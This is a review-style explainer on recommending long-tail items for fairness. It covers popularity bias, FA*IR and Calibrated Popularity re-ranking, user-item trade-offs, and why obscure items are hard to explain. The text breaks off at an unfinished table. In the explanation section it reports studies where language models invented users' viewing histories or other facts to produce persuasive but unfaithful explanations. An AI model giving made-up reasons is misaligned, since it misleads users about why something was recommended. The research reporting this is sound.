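# Recommending Long-Tail Items for Fairness: Effects on User Satisfaction and Explanation

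## Tail items, item fairness and the two claimed conflicts with users

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each person sees first from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. It may recommend films, songs, products, online courses or loan requests on a microlending site, where members of the public lend small sums to strangers. Most systems favour items that are already popular. In response, researchers and some companies have built versions that reserve places for rarely chosen items, often arguing that the people behind those items deserve a fair chance of an audience. But places are limited, so an obscure film that gains one pushes out a film that the system scored higher for that viewer. The obscure film may not suit the viewer, and the system may have no believable reason to give for showing it.

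### From past behaviour to a short list

A recommender system uses a record of people's ratings, purchases, clicks and plays to compute a score for each pair of user and item. This score, called the item's predicted relevance, estimates how well the item suits the user, and it can be wrong. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems*, write it as y = f(u, v), where u is the user, v the item and f the function that the system has learned from the record. The system then sorts the items by score and shows the top few, usually ten or twenty.

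Abdollahpouri's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, describes the classic ways of computing f. User-based filtering finds the people whose past ratings most resemble a given user's and uses their ratings to fill in the user's missing ones. Item-based filtering looks for items whose pattern of ratings resembles that of items the user has already rated. Matrix factorisation gives every user and every item a short row of numbers, adjusts the rows until multiplying a user's row by an item's row roughly reproduces the known ratings, and then uses the same multiplication to predict ratings for items the user hasn't rated. All of these methods rely on overlap between people's ratings and ignore plot, genre and sound, so they have little data on an item that few people have rated.

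This lack of data makes predictions for unpopular items less accurate. *KuaiSearch*, a 2026 study of product search on an e-commerce platform, measured how often its best model ranked a product that the user went for above one that the user passed over (ROC-AUC). Random ranking would score 0.5. The model scored 0.661 on the most popular 20% of products and 0.618 on the other 80%. A low predicted score for an obscure item may therefore mean that the item is a poor match, or that the system has too little data to tell.

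### Head, mid and tail

In almost any catalogue, a few items are very popular and most get little attention. Researchers call the popular items the head, the unpopular ones the tail, and any group between them the mid. They draw these boundaries in different places, and the differences are large enough to change results. *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 123 papers and found the head defined as the top 20%, 10% or even 1% of items. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) takes the top 20% of items as the head and calls all the rest long-tail. It also separates out the most active 5% of users.

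Another method counts interactions instead of items. The head is the most popular items that together draw 20% of all ratings or plays, the tail is the least popular items that together draw the bottom 20%, and the mid is the rest. The two methods can produce heads of very different sizes from the same data. MovieLens 1M, a public dataset widely used in this research, holds about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) divides the films by item count, which gives a head of roughly 740. *Addressing the Multistakeholder Impact of Popularity Bias in Recommendation Through Calibration* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) divides them by share of ratings, which gives a head of 111, so a film ranked 500th is in the head only in the 2023 paper.

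The gap is even wider in music. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) divided a catalogue of 2.2 million songs by share of listening and found 0.57% of songs in the head, 22.99% in the mid and 76.44% in the tail. The tail therefore contained about 1.7 million songs. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) had already argued that the threshold has to depend on the catalogue.

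### Shown more, chosen more, shown more again

Popularity bias is the tendency of a recommender to show popular items more often than users' own histories warrant. Some authors use the term for the lopsided data itself, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues would reserve it for cases where the tendency harms someone or makes the system less useful. The bias reinforces itself. A film with many ratings gets high scores for many people and so appears near the top of many lists, where people look most. Some of them choose the film, and the system logs those choices, so it has more data on the film at the next retraining. A film that appeared on nobody's list gathers no new ratings, so retraining adds no evidence of who would have liked it.

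A single pass through this loop can add a lot. In a case that Ungruh and colleagues cite in rounded figures, 3% of items had over 20% of the ratings but received 60% to 100% of the recommendations. They credit it to Abdollahpouri, and the underlying numbers are in both the dissertation and the 2020 paper. The items are the 111 head films of MovieLens 1M, just under 3% of the catalogue. The researchers trained four standard algorithms on the ratings and counted how many recommendations went to these films.

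| Algorithm | How it works | Share of recommendations going to the 111 films |
|---|---|---|
| RankALS | Matrix factorisation that aims to get the order of items right | over 64% |
| Biased-MF | Matrix factorisation that aims to predict each rating | over 74% |
| User-based filtering | Borrows from similar users | 99% |
| Item-based filtering | Looks for similar items | almost 100% |

If the lists had mirrored the ratings, the 111 films would have taken a little over 20% of the places, but they took three to five times that. The two filtering methods recommended no films from the tail.

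These results come from one film dataset and algorithms that were already well established in 2020, and nobody watched films from the recommended lists. The lean toward popular items can be much weaker elsewhere. Abdollahpouri ran the same algorithms on listening data from the music service Last.fm and found less amplification, which the dissertation attributes to popularity being spread more evenly. Close to 45% of MovieLens users had rated the most popular film, while fewer than 14% of Last.fm users had played the most popular album. Ungruh and colleagues, using their own catalogue and 40 participants, saw RankALS fill 94% of places with mid songs, 6% with head songs and none with tail songs.

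Evidence on what happens over many rounds of the feedback loop comes mainly from simulation. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchase and Last.fm listening histories, then let simulated users choose for 24 monthly rounds, retraining the recommender after each. They varied how often users took an item from the recommended list instead of finding one themselves. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and approaches 1 when a few items account for all sales. Under one algorithm on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations and 0.95 when they always followed them. Another algorithm, a form of item-based filtering, also sent more purchases to mid-ranked and niche products. On Last.fm the changes were mild, and the top tracks gained plays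 mostly from people who already listened to them. On both datasets, concentration grew quickly at first and then levelled off. The size of the effect evidently depends on the catalogue, the algorithm and the modellers' assumptions about how people choose without recommendations.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a similar result from a large field test at a North American retailer. A recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones even more, which left total sales less diverse than before.

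*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that the feedback loop can also help by bringing good items to more people, and that it is hard to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or because of the recommender system.

### Why exposure became a question of fairness

Exposure is how often and how prominently an item is shown to users. The people who supply the items depend on it almost entirely. A musician whose songs are never recommended gains no listeners, and a borrower whose request sits on the last page may get no loan, even if the request is sound. In the MovieLens case, Abdollahpouri and colleagues also counted recommendations by director. Item-based filtering gave half of all recommendations to films by three of the 831 directors, and none to films by the least popular group of directors. Jin and colleagues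 report that Amazon tended to recommend items from larger merchants, so smaller ones struggled to compete even with better prices or quality. They also report that online course platforms rarely recommended courses by teachers outside the United States.

Item fairness is the aim that items or groups of items get a fair share of exposure. When the concern is the people behind the items, researchers call it provider fairness. What counts as a fair share is open to dispute. Klimashevskaia and colleagues argue that giving more exposure to arbitrary little-known artists serves no fairness goal by itself, since some items are unpopular because they are poor or appeal to few people. They think a fairness argument needs a further reason, for instance that a group of artists has historically lacked the same chance to reach a wide audience. Many papers give no such reason and treat any shift towards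 the tail as a gain in fairness.

User fairness is the separate aim of giving different users recommendations of comparable quality. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish the two aims by what each side wants: producers want visibility and consumers want relevance. Popularity bias can undermine both kinds of fairness. Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, sorted film viewers into niche, diverse and blockbuster-focused groups and found that many algorithms gave lists full of popular films even to people who had watched many obscure ones.

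A single correction can sometimes serve both item fairness and users' tastes, but not always. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues, 2021) gives a small invented example in which two algorithms each recommend five items to three users. Both show the same eleven items, each the same number of times, so suppliers get identical exposure and every measure of item fairness comes out equal. One algorithm recommends the obscure items to the user who likes them. The other recommends many of them to the user who likes hits, and recommends hits to the user who prefers obscure items.

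### The taste claim and the explanation claim

The taste claim is that tail items added to a list for fairness suit users less than the items they replace. This is partly true by arithmetic. If a list holds the items with the highest predicted relevance, any substitution by a re-ranking algorithm, which reorders or replaces items in a finished list, can only lower the total score or leave it unchanged. Rahmani and colleagues measured such a loss in offline tests. Averaged over eight datasets and four algorithms, a correction for producers alone lowered accuracy from 0.2832 to 0.2756, or just under 3%. These losses don't necessarily mean that people like the new list less, because the scores are least reliable for the items that move up, and a user with niche tastes may have wanted those items all along.

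The claim about explanation has two parts. First, an item recommended for fairness lacks a believable reason that refers to the user, such as "because you watched X". Second, users react badly when such a reason is missing or unconvincing. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) supports the second part, saying that people who cannot see the logic of a recommendation may come to doubt the system, grow frustrated when a suggestion seems inaccurate, and suspect that the system is arbitrary or biased. The survey offers this as a reason to care about explanation and gives no data for it at that point. Either part could be false while the other is true. A system might find a convincing reason for an obscure song, or listeners might not care much why a song was recommended as long as they enjoy it.

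### What counts as a cost to users

Studies that seem to disagree about whether users suffer have sometimes measured different things. Satisfaction, in the strict sense, is what people report when asked. Ungruh and colleagues, for example, had listeners use a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with separate sets of statements about the whole playlist, the songs they had picked from it and the usefulness of the system. A person can be pleased with one of these and indifferent to another.

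Clicks and plays are easier to collect, and they record what people did, but people can only click on what they see. In the same study, the mix of popular and less popular songs that listeners picked followed the mix in the list they were shown, so a pick is weak evidence of what they would have chosen from the full catalogue. Long-term use is a separate measure of whether people come back and how much they keep watching or buying. Klimashevskaia and colleagues give the example of a news site that promotes celebrity gossip, where clicks may rise at once while readers' engagement falls over the longer run.

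Each kind of evidence on the two claims has a different limitation. Offline tests hide part of a historical record and check whether the algorithm can predict it. They are fast and easy to repeat, but they tend to count a tail item as a miss when the user never had the chance to try it, which biases the test against tail items. Records of viewing, listening and rating show what large numbers of people chose over months or years, but the recommender running at the time influenced those choices.

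Controlled experiments give comparable groups different lists or explanations, so they can show that the list or explanation caused a change in what people say. However, the setting is artificial and the groups are often small. Familiarity can also affect the answers. Abdollahpouri mentions a study in which participants would pay more for films they already knew. Field tests on live services, where one group of customers gets the new system and another keeps the old one, avoid most of these problems, but they are expensive and usually record clicks rather than opinions.

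Interviews are a good way to learn why someone distrusts a recommendation or accepts a fairness motive, though what a few dozen people say about a system may not match how they would use it. For a long time, researchers on popularity bias hardly used interviews. Klimashevskaia and colleagues, whose literature search ran to January 2024, found that the great majority of the work used offline tests and that none of the papers they collected relied on interviews.

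## What fairness re-ranking does to a user's list: algorithms and theory

A re-ranking algorithm often starts from the hundred items with the highest predicted relevance for a user and picks a short list from them under an extra condition. How much the user loses depends on that condition. FA\*IR imposes the same quota on everyone's list, while Calibrated Popularity matches each list to the mix of popular and obscure items in the user's history.

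### FA\*IR: a quota at every depth of the list

Recruiters read job-site search results from the top and stop at some point. In *FA\*IR*, Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) collected search results from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists returned 27% women in the first 40 places but only one woman in the first ten. A quota for the whole list would do little for women the recruiter never reaches, so FA\*IR sets a minimum for every prefix of the list (the first place, the first two places, the first three and so on).

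The minimum comes from a binomial test. The operator chooses p, the target share of protected candidates, and α, the acceptable risk of rejecting a fair list by accident. Suppose p is 0.5 and α is 0.1. If a fair coin decided each place, the first three places would all go to unprotected candidates 12.5% of the time. That is above α, so a list that starts this way passes. The first four would all go to unprotected candidates 6.25% of the time, which is below α, so the first four places need at least one protected candidate. By the same calculation, the first seven need at least two, the first nine at least three and the first twelve at least four.

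FA\*IR sorts the protected and unprotected candidates into two queues by score and fills the list from the top. Where the table requires another protected candidate, it takes the highest-scoring one left in that queue. Otherwise, it takes the higher-scoring of the two candidates at the front of the queues. Zehlike and colleagues proved that no other list that meets the minimums and keeps each group in score order has a smaller gap between the highest-scoring candidate left out and the lowest-scoring one included.

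Testing every prefix gives a fair list many chances to fail by bad luck. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the significance threshold α, from 0.1 to about 0.02 for a list of 100 places at p = 0.5. For short lists with a low p, no threshold gives exactly the intended error rate. The examples below use the uncorrected table.

### The same quota for two users

In a recommender, the protected candidates are the less popular, or tail, items. For a list of five places, raising p to 0.6 requires one tail item in the first three places and two in the first five. Suppose user A's best head items have predicted relevance 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.84, and A's best tail items score 0.80 and 0.62. Without a quota, A gets the five head items, and their total predicted relevance is 4.47. The quota replaces the items at 0.86 and 0.84 with the two tail items, which lowers the total to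 4.19, a loss of about 6%.

Most of that loss comes from the second tail item. Replacing the 0.84 item with the 0.80 one lowers the total by 0.04, while replacing the 0.86 item with the 0.62 one lowers it by 0.24. At p = 0.5 the table requires only one tail item in five places, so A would lose less than 1%. FA\*IR also has to put the 0.80 item in third place, above one that scores 0.90, and the total does not reflect this change in order.

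User B has the same head items, but B's best two tail items score 0.93 and 0.91. B's top five scores are therefore 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90, with tail items in second and fourth place. This list already meets the quota at every depth, so FA\*IR leaves it unchanged.

The entire loss falls on A, who appears less interested in tail items. FA\*IR ignores a user's history, so it requires the same minimum number of tail items for someone who has never chosen an obscure film as for someone who watches mostly obscure films.

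### Calibrated Popularity: a target taken from the user's history

Calibrated Popularity, which Abdollahpouri and colleagues introduced in 2020, sets a different target for each user. It borrows an idea from Steck, who argued that someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get recommendations in roughly that proportion. Abdollahpouri's group applied the same idea to popularity. From a set of candidates, the method picks the list L that maximises

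(1 − λ) · Rel(L) − λ · J(P, Q(L))

Rel(L) is the sum of the predicted relevance scores in the list. P holds the shares of head, mid and tail items in the user's history, with each item weighted by the user's rating, and Q(L) holds the shares in the list. J measures how much P and Q(L) differ. The operator sets λ between 0, where the original ranking is unchanged, and 1, where only J determines the list.

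J is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, average the two mixes to get M, then measure how far each one is from M:

J(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over head, mid and tail. With logarithms to base 2, J is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If a user's history is 30% head, 20% mid and 50% tail, and their list is 70% head, 30% mid and no tail, J is about 0.32. Steck used a simpler measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can become infinite when a list has no items from one category. Recommendation lists often contain no tail items, so Abdollahpouri's group needed a measure that stays finite.

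Trying every possible list is impractical, since a hundred candidates yield about 17 trillion lists of ten. The method instead builds the list one item at a time, each time adding the candidate that most improves the formula's value.

For user A, the outcome now depends on the past. If A has only ever chosen head items, the original list matches the history exactly, J is zero and no value of λ below 1 changes anything. Suppose instead that A has the same scores but a history of 60% head and 40% tail items. The formula then gives these results:

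| Tail items in A's list | Total predicted relevance | J | Formula at λ = 0.5 | Formula at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 0.236 | 2.117 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 4.43 | 0.035 | **2.198** | 0.412 |
| 2 | 4.19 | 0 | 2.095 | **0.419** |

At λ = 0.5, A gets one tail item, because the relevance lost by adding a second would outweigh the gain from a better match. At λ = 0.9, A gets both. This lowers predicted relevance by 6%, as the quota does, but for a user who has chosen tail items before.

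Abdollahpouri and colleagues compared the two methods on MovieLens in 2021, treating mid and tail items together as FA\*IR's protected group. Both methods chose ten films from 100 candidates. The average distance between users' lists and their histories, measured by J, was 0.368 before re-ranking, 0.268 under FA\*IR and 0.152 under Calibrated Popularity. FA\*IR met its quota with mid items and recommended no tail films, even to users with many in their histories. Its lists matched the histories of blockbuster fans more closely than those of niche viewers, while Calibrated Popularity matched both about equally well. The share of the catalogue recommended to at least one user rose from 19.4% to 19.8% under FA\*IR and to 28.1% under Calibrated Popularity. Both methods lost some accuracy on held-out ratings, Calibrated Popularity more than FA\*IR.

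Because Calibrated Popularity follows users' habits, it does not guarantee suppliers any exposure. If every user's history consisted of hits, it would recommend only hits.

A list can also match the user's mix of popular and unpopular items without matching their taste. Abdollahpouri's group points out that a documentary and a film noir can both be unpopular, and a fan of one may have no interest in the other. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) criticizes J for comparing only the shares of three groups, which misses any difference within a group. In a music catalogue whose tail holds 1.7 million songs, a listener who likes songs with a few thousand plays could get songs with three plays, and J would still show a perfect match. J is also symmetric, so a list that is too popular for the user can receive the same score as one that is too obscure.

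Personalising the correction by sending tail items mainly to users with flexible tastes can reduce the total loss of relevance, but Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) note in *Who Pays?* that these users then bear the burden of fairness for everyone else. Some users could also learn to look inflexible, for example by shaping their profiles, and so shift the burden onto others.

### When item fairness is free

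Users A and B show that the same rule can cost one person 6% and another nothing. What it costs users as a whole depends on how much their tastes differ. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, studied this in a model where a platform shows each user one item, possibly chosen at random. Showing item j to user i is worth w(i, j) to both the user and the item's supplier, as when a purchase benefits both sides. The model tracks two quantities:

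- A user's outcome is the expected value of what they see, divided by the value of their favourite item.
- An item's outcome is the expected value it receives, divided by what it would receive if everyone saw it.

The platform maximizes the worst-off user's outcome, provided that the worst-off item gets at least a fraction γ of the highest minimum outcome the platform could achieve for items. The item-fairness requirement ranges from none at γ = 0 to the strictest possible at γ = 1. The price of fairness is the proportion by which the worst-off user's outcome falls when γ rises from 0 to 1.

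A case with two songs and 100 listeners, modelled on one of theirs, shows how listeners' losses depend on their tastes. Half the listeners value song X at 0.9 and song Y at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite preference. If everyone gets their favourite, both songs do as well as any fair arrangement allows and no listener gives up anything. If all 100 instead prefer X by the same margin, maximal item fairness requires the platform to play Y half the time, and each listener's expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a loss of 44%.

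Greenwood and colleagues proved a general version for any number of items and two types of user who rank them in opposite orders. The price of fairness is lowest when the two types are equally common and rises as the split becomes more uneven. They therefore advise platforms to apply item fairness across the whole user base rather than separately within groups of like-minded users, where the trade-off is steepest.

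Diverse tastes help only if somebody wants each item. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example with three creators and three groups of users. The best assignment for users gives the first creator 200 of every 210 recommendations, the second ten and the third none. A small group likes the second creator best, and nobody much likes the third. A rule that guarantees every creator a minimum number of recommendations protects the second but also forces the third's items on people who don't want them, because exposure counts don't measure whether users liked what they saw.

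### Why users the system knows least can lose most

A new user has no history, so a platform may estimate their taste as the average of everyone else's. Greenwood and colleagues analysed how item fairness affects these users. Suppose there are three songs, X, Y and Z, and 40% of listeners value X at 1, Z at 0.02 and Y at 0.01. Another 40% have the same values with X and Y swapped. The remaining 20% are new. Each has one of these two tastes, but the system doesn't know which, so it estimates that they value X and Y at 0.505 each and Z at 0.02.

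Without item fairness, a newcomer gets X or Y and has an even chance of hearing their favourite. With maximal item fairness, Z must also be played to someone. An established fan of X contributes 1 to X's utility, while a newcomer appears to contribute only about half that to either X or Y. According to the estimates, giving Z its share therefore loses the least when Z is played to newcomers, and the optimal solution plays them only Z. Newcomers get 2% of what their favourite would have given them, while established listeners keep about 64%.

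By the theorem, misestimation alone reduces the worst-off user's outcome by at most half when there is no item fairness. With maximal item fairness, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the entire outcome. This can happen even though the platform's stated goal is to protect that user, because the protection relies on the wrong estimates.

To see whether real preferences behave this way, Greenwood's group built a recommender for arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication. They compared the text of each author's papers from before 2020 with that of 14,307 computer science papers from 2020 and used the similarity as the value w. Without a fairness rule, on average, more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader. They then repeatedly sampled 200 papers and 500 authors and varied γ.

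Item fairness made readers' recommendations only slightly worse on average up to about γ = 0.9, after which they worsened steeply. The loss was larger when all 500 authors came from one cluster with similar interests, as the theory predicted. The experiment gave less support to the warning about new users. When the researchers treated 10% of authors as unknown, those authors got poor recommendations, but item fairness did not widen the gap between them and correctly estimated users, because their recommendations were already too poor to get much worse.

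This reassurance depends partly on the definition of fairness. An appendix to *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) repeats the experiment with two other measures, one that counts everyone's outcome and one that adds up the three worst outcomes. Under both, the harm from misestimation did grow as item fairness approached its maximum.

### Newer results on the size of the cost

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, proved an upper limit on the revenue a platform loses to fairness. The limit depends on the gap between what the fairness rule guarantees each side and what each side would have received anyway, so the loss should be small when the gap is small. User B's list is a simple case with no gap.

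In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) found that the favourable results for single recommendations don't carry over well to lists. They extended the model to lists of one, five and ten items and tested it on Amazon reviews, MovieLens and simulated data. They confirmed that producer fairness barely reduced relevance when each user got one item. With ten items and the strictest fairness, users' average predicted relevance fell by 15% to 25%. They argue that a list has to go beyond each person's best match, so the loss in relevance from moving exposure adds up over places that already hold weaker items.

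Arithmetic also partly explains why guaranteeing every film a minimum number of appearances didn't worsen recommendations when each user's list had one place. The MovieLens data in this test had 943 users and 1,680 films, so one place per user can't cover every film. The highest minimum the platform can guarantee is therefore zero, which requires no change to anyone's list. With ten places each, the platform can guarantee every film five appearances, and it has to find users for films that few people want. The model also treats all places in a list as equally visible, though on a real page a weak match in tenth place probably harms the user less than one at the top.

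The loss in accuracy also depends on which items lose their places. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, compare item fairness to a tax on sellers, who pass some of it on to buyers as higher prices. In re-ranking, users get less accurate recommendations instead, and how much accuracy they lose depends on how easily one group of items can stand in for another. They lose little when exposure is taken from a very well-served group, but taking it from a group only slightly better off than the one in need reduces accuracy more and helps less. The paper also shows that many common fairness measures are versions of one formula, with a parameter for how much weight goes to the worst-off group. Two studies can therefore report different accuracy losses because they set this parameter differently.

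Some of the lost relevance comes from the algorithm and would disappear with a better one. Many fairness methods train the recommender to give each item a single adjusted score and then sort by it. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) proved in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that this approach can't always reach the best available balance between relevance and fairness, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of relevance. For example, a list might have one tail item and three head items, all equally relevant. Under a standard discount for lower positions, putting the tail item second gives it about as much attention as the average head item. But if every head item gets one score and every tail item another, sorting can only put the tail item first or last. The right position depends on what else is in the list, which a fixed score can't reflect.

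Re-ranking avoids this limit because it evaluates the list as a whole. However, many re-rankers, including FA\*IR and Calibrated Popularity, work greedily, choosing one item at a time and never revisiting a choice. In experiments, Singh and colleagues found that building several partial lists and comparing them before choosing one did better than either sorting by score or choosing greedily, and often came close to the result of checking every possible order.

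### The cost is only as reliable as the scores

All of these losses are measured in estimated relevance or something close to it. User A's 6% is a drop in what the system predicted A would like, and the 15% to 25% is a drop in the output of a trained model. Such predictions are weakest for unpopular items, which can have very little training data. Rahmani and colleagues found that about 23% of MovieLens films had fewer than ten interactions available for training, and 63% of items in a Last.fm dataset had fewer than twenty.

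For user A, the re-ranked list would be as good as the original only if the two tail items were worth an average of 0.14 more than the system predicted. The system could well have underestimated them, since many algorithms pull scores for little-known items towards the average.

The true loss to A could instead exceed 6%. A re-ranker picks the highest-scoring tail items from a large number, and when scores are noisy, the highest scores tend to be overestimates. The chosen items will then on average be worse than their scores suggest. Which effect is stronger depends on the catalogue and the algorithm, and the theory doesn't settle it.

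The arXiv experiment avoids the shortage of data because it scores new papers by their text and needs no reader history. But text similarity is a weak stand-in for interest. When Greenwood's group checked whether it predicted which papers authors went on to cite, the fit was 0.089, where 1 would be perfect.

If poor scores are part of the problem, a system can improve them instead of overruling them. In *When Popularity Fails*, Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026) change how the system represents each user, giving more weight to the obscure items that person has already chosen. In offline tests, this made the ranking of tail items up to 69.8% more accurate without lowering overall quality, so at least some of the apparent conflict between tail items and users' tastes came from how the model was trained.

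A field trial with real viewers also gives reason to doubt the scores. *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation* (Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues, 2023) found that even inserting tail films at random, rather than by predicted relevance, did not reduce clicks at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2.

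## Why a tail item is hard to explain

When a system scores an obscure film, the ratings it lacks are often the ones it would need to explain why it recommended the film. Services increasingly want to give such explanations, and *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon and Instagram have begun to do so. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), Spotify found that people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they learned why the service had recommended it.

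Tail items are hard to explain partly because the system lacks data about them and partly because, after re-ranking, a fairness rule helps determine their place in the list. An explanation that refers only to the user's taste leaves out that rule, however much data the system has.

### What each kind of explanation needs

One simple explanation cites other people, as in "viewers with similar taste gave this film 4.5 out of 5". It works only if similar viewers have rated the film. Suppose a system compares each person with their 50 nearest neighbours among the 6,040 users of MovieLens 1M. If neighbours were typical users, about 25 of the 50 would have rated a film that half of all users had rated. For a film with ten ratings, the expected number is 0.08, and the system would have nobody to cite for more than nine users in ten. Real neighbours probably share more obscure films than chance would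 suggest, but the shortage remains. Ge and colleagues also warn of a privacy risk, because telling someone which friend clicked on a product exposes that friend's activity. With only one or two raters, removing the name may not hide who it was.

A reason such as "because you liked *Taken*" refers to the user's own history instead. The strict version is a counterfactual explanation, the smallest set of past choices whose removal would have changed the top recommendation. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who is recommended *John Wick* because of *Taken* and *The Equalizer*, and would have been recommended *Mean Girls* without them. They used ACCENT, which estimates how much each past choice influenced a recommendation's score and looks for the smallest set whose removal would let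 another of the top five recommendations overtake the first.

The search fails more often when data are sparse. ACCENT found no explanation in 14.56% of cases on MovieLens, where the average user has rated about 4% of the films. It found none in 27.09% of cases on Amazon video games, where the average customer has rated 0.03% of the products. Both figures are for whole datasets, not tail items alone.

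The explanations that ACCENT did find tended to cite popular items from a user's history, because these items supply more training data and so influence the model more. Someone who mostly watches obscure films may therefore be told that a recommendation comes from the one blockbuster they saw. To correct this, Hasami and Mansoury had a language model summarise each user's taste, then dropped the past choices that fitted the summary least. On MovieLens, the films cited in explanations came slightly closer in popularity to those each user usually watches, but the share of cases without any explanation rose to 21.16%.

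An explanation based on features such as genre, director or setting needs only a film's catalogue entry, however few people have chosen the film. This makes it the easiest explanation to give for a tail item, but it can be weak because thousands of films may share a genre.

A knowledge graph combines these sources into one network, in which users, items, brands and words are points, and relations such as "bought" or "made by" link them. A path from the user to the item serves as the explanation. Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate this with a shopper called Luna. One path leads her to a bracelet because another customer bought both the bracelet and the same key chain as Luna. Another path leads from a word in a review she wrote to a shiny hairpin, and a third leads from the brand of her handbag to a sweater. A product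 that nobody has bought can't be reached through other customers' purchases, but it can still be reached through its brand.

Such a path can still be a weak reason for a recommendation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that connects a user who had watched *Interstellar* to *Dark Water* through the label "drama film".

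Reviews offer more specific reasons, and some systems learn to write explanations by imitating them, but a film with two reviews gives them little to imitate. Even with many reviews, the generated explanations can be generic. *FIRE* (2025) criticises examples such as "this is a great movie" and "it was a good movie". Reviews also record what people felt afterwards, which may not reflect why they chose the item. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) makes this point about reviews of places on Google Maps.

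A language model can write a fluent reason for any title, however obscure, because it learned about films from general text as well as from a platform's ratings. General text may cover a film well even if it is rare on the platform. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) found that this general knowledge did not make up for missing platform data. It compared items that a model rarely suggests before training on the platform's data with items that are rare in those data. After training, accuracy was lowest for items that were rare on the platform, especially those the model had favoured beforehand. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found a similar weakness on MovieLens, where less popular films made up 40.0% of the models' wrong predictions and only 15.4% of the correct ones.

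Those two results concern choosing items, and a model might describe an obscure film well even if it can't predict who will like it. But MovieLens is an easy test of this. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised 80.76% of MovieLens 1M, against 12.9% for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A model that describes these films accurately may have no information about a self-published song.

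A model that lacks facts about an item may invent them. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists made-up explanations and bias involving long-tail items among the weaknesses of large language models. It suggests retrieving current information about the user and the item before the model writes. Retrieval works only if somebody has recorded that information, so it helps most with tail items that have good catalogue entries.

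### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces the user and faithful if it states the real cause of the recommendation. Both people and software can give plausible explanations that are not faithful. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

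Wardatzky and colleagues showed that the explanation for a recommendation can be far from the reason the system made it. They had a language model explain film recommendations that came from a knowledge graph. Some prompts included the path that had produced the recommendation. Others gave the film's title, described the reader as an occasional viewer and asked for an explanation that would make the system more transparent, but included no facts about the user or the system. Given these prompts, the model invented a viewing history or a fondness for some genre.

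The researchers then asked 216 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including satisfaction and how well the text helped them understand why the film was recommended. Explanations written without the facts averaged 3.63, the highest of the five types tested, while those written from the true path alone averaged 3.12, the lowest.

Length may account for part of this difference. The path explanations were usually a single sentence, and longer explanations got higher ratings throughout the study. The participants also rated recommendations meant for somebody else, so they had no reason to notice a false claim about the viewer's history. A real viewer would probably notice if an explanation wrongly said they loved westerns.

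A convincing explanation can also hide a poor match between item and user. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reviews evidence that people often find a language model's explanations persuasive even when its answer is wrong, which may make the error harder to catch.

Checking an explanation's facts doesn't establish whether it gives the real reason for a recommendation. *HELM* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, checks an explanation's claims against the item's catalogue data. An explanation that correctly describes a film as a family drama would pass, even if genre played no part in the recommendation. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) calls this problem the faithfulness gap, in which an explanation written after the decision may merely rationalise it. Park and colleagues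 try to avoid this by training one model to choose items and give its reasons together. If a separate fairness step then rearranges the list, those reasons don't account for the changes.

### Four ways to present a film that the quota moved up

With the quota at p = 0.6, the last of the five places in User A's list went to a tail film with a predicted relevance of 0.62, ahead of head films at 0.86 and 0.84. Suppose the film is a little-known drama set in a fishing village, and A rated *Manchester by the Sea* highly. The service could present the film in four ways.

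| Option | What A sees | What it conveys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
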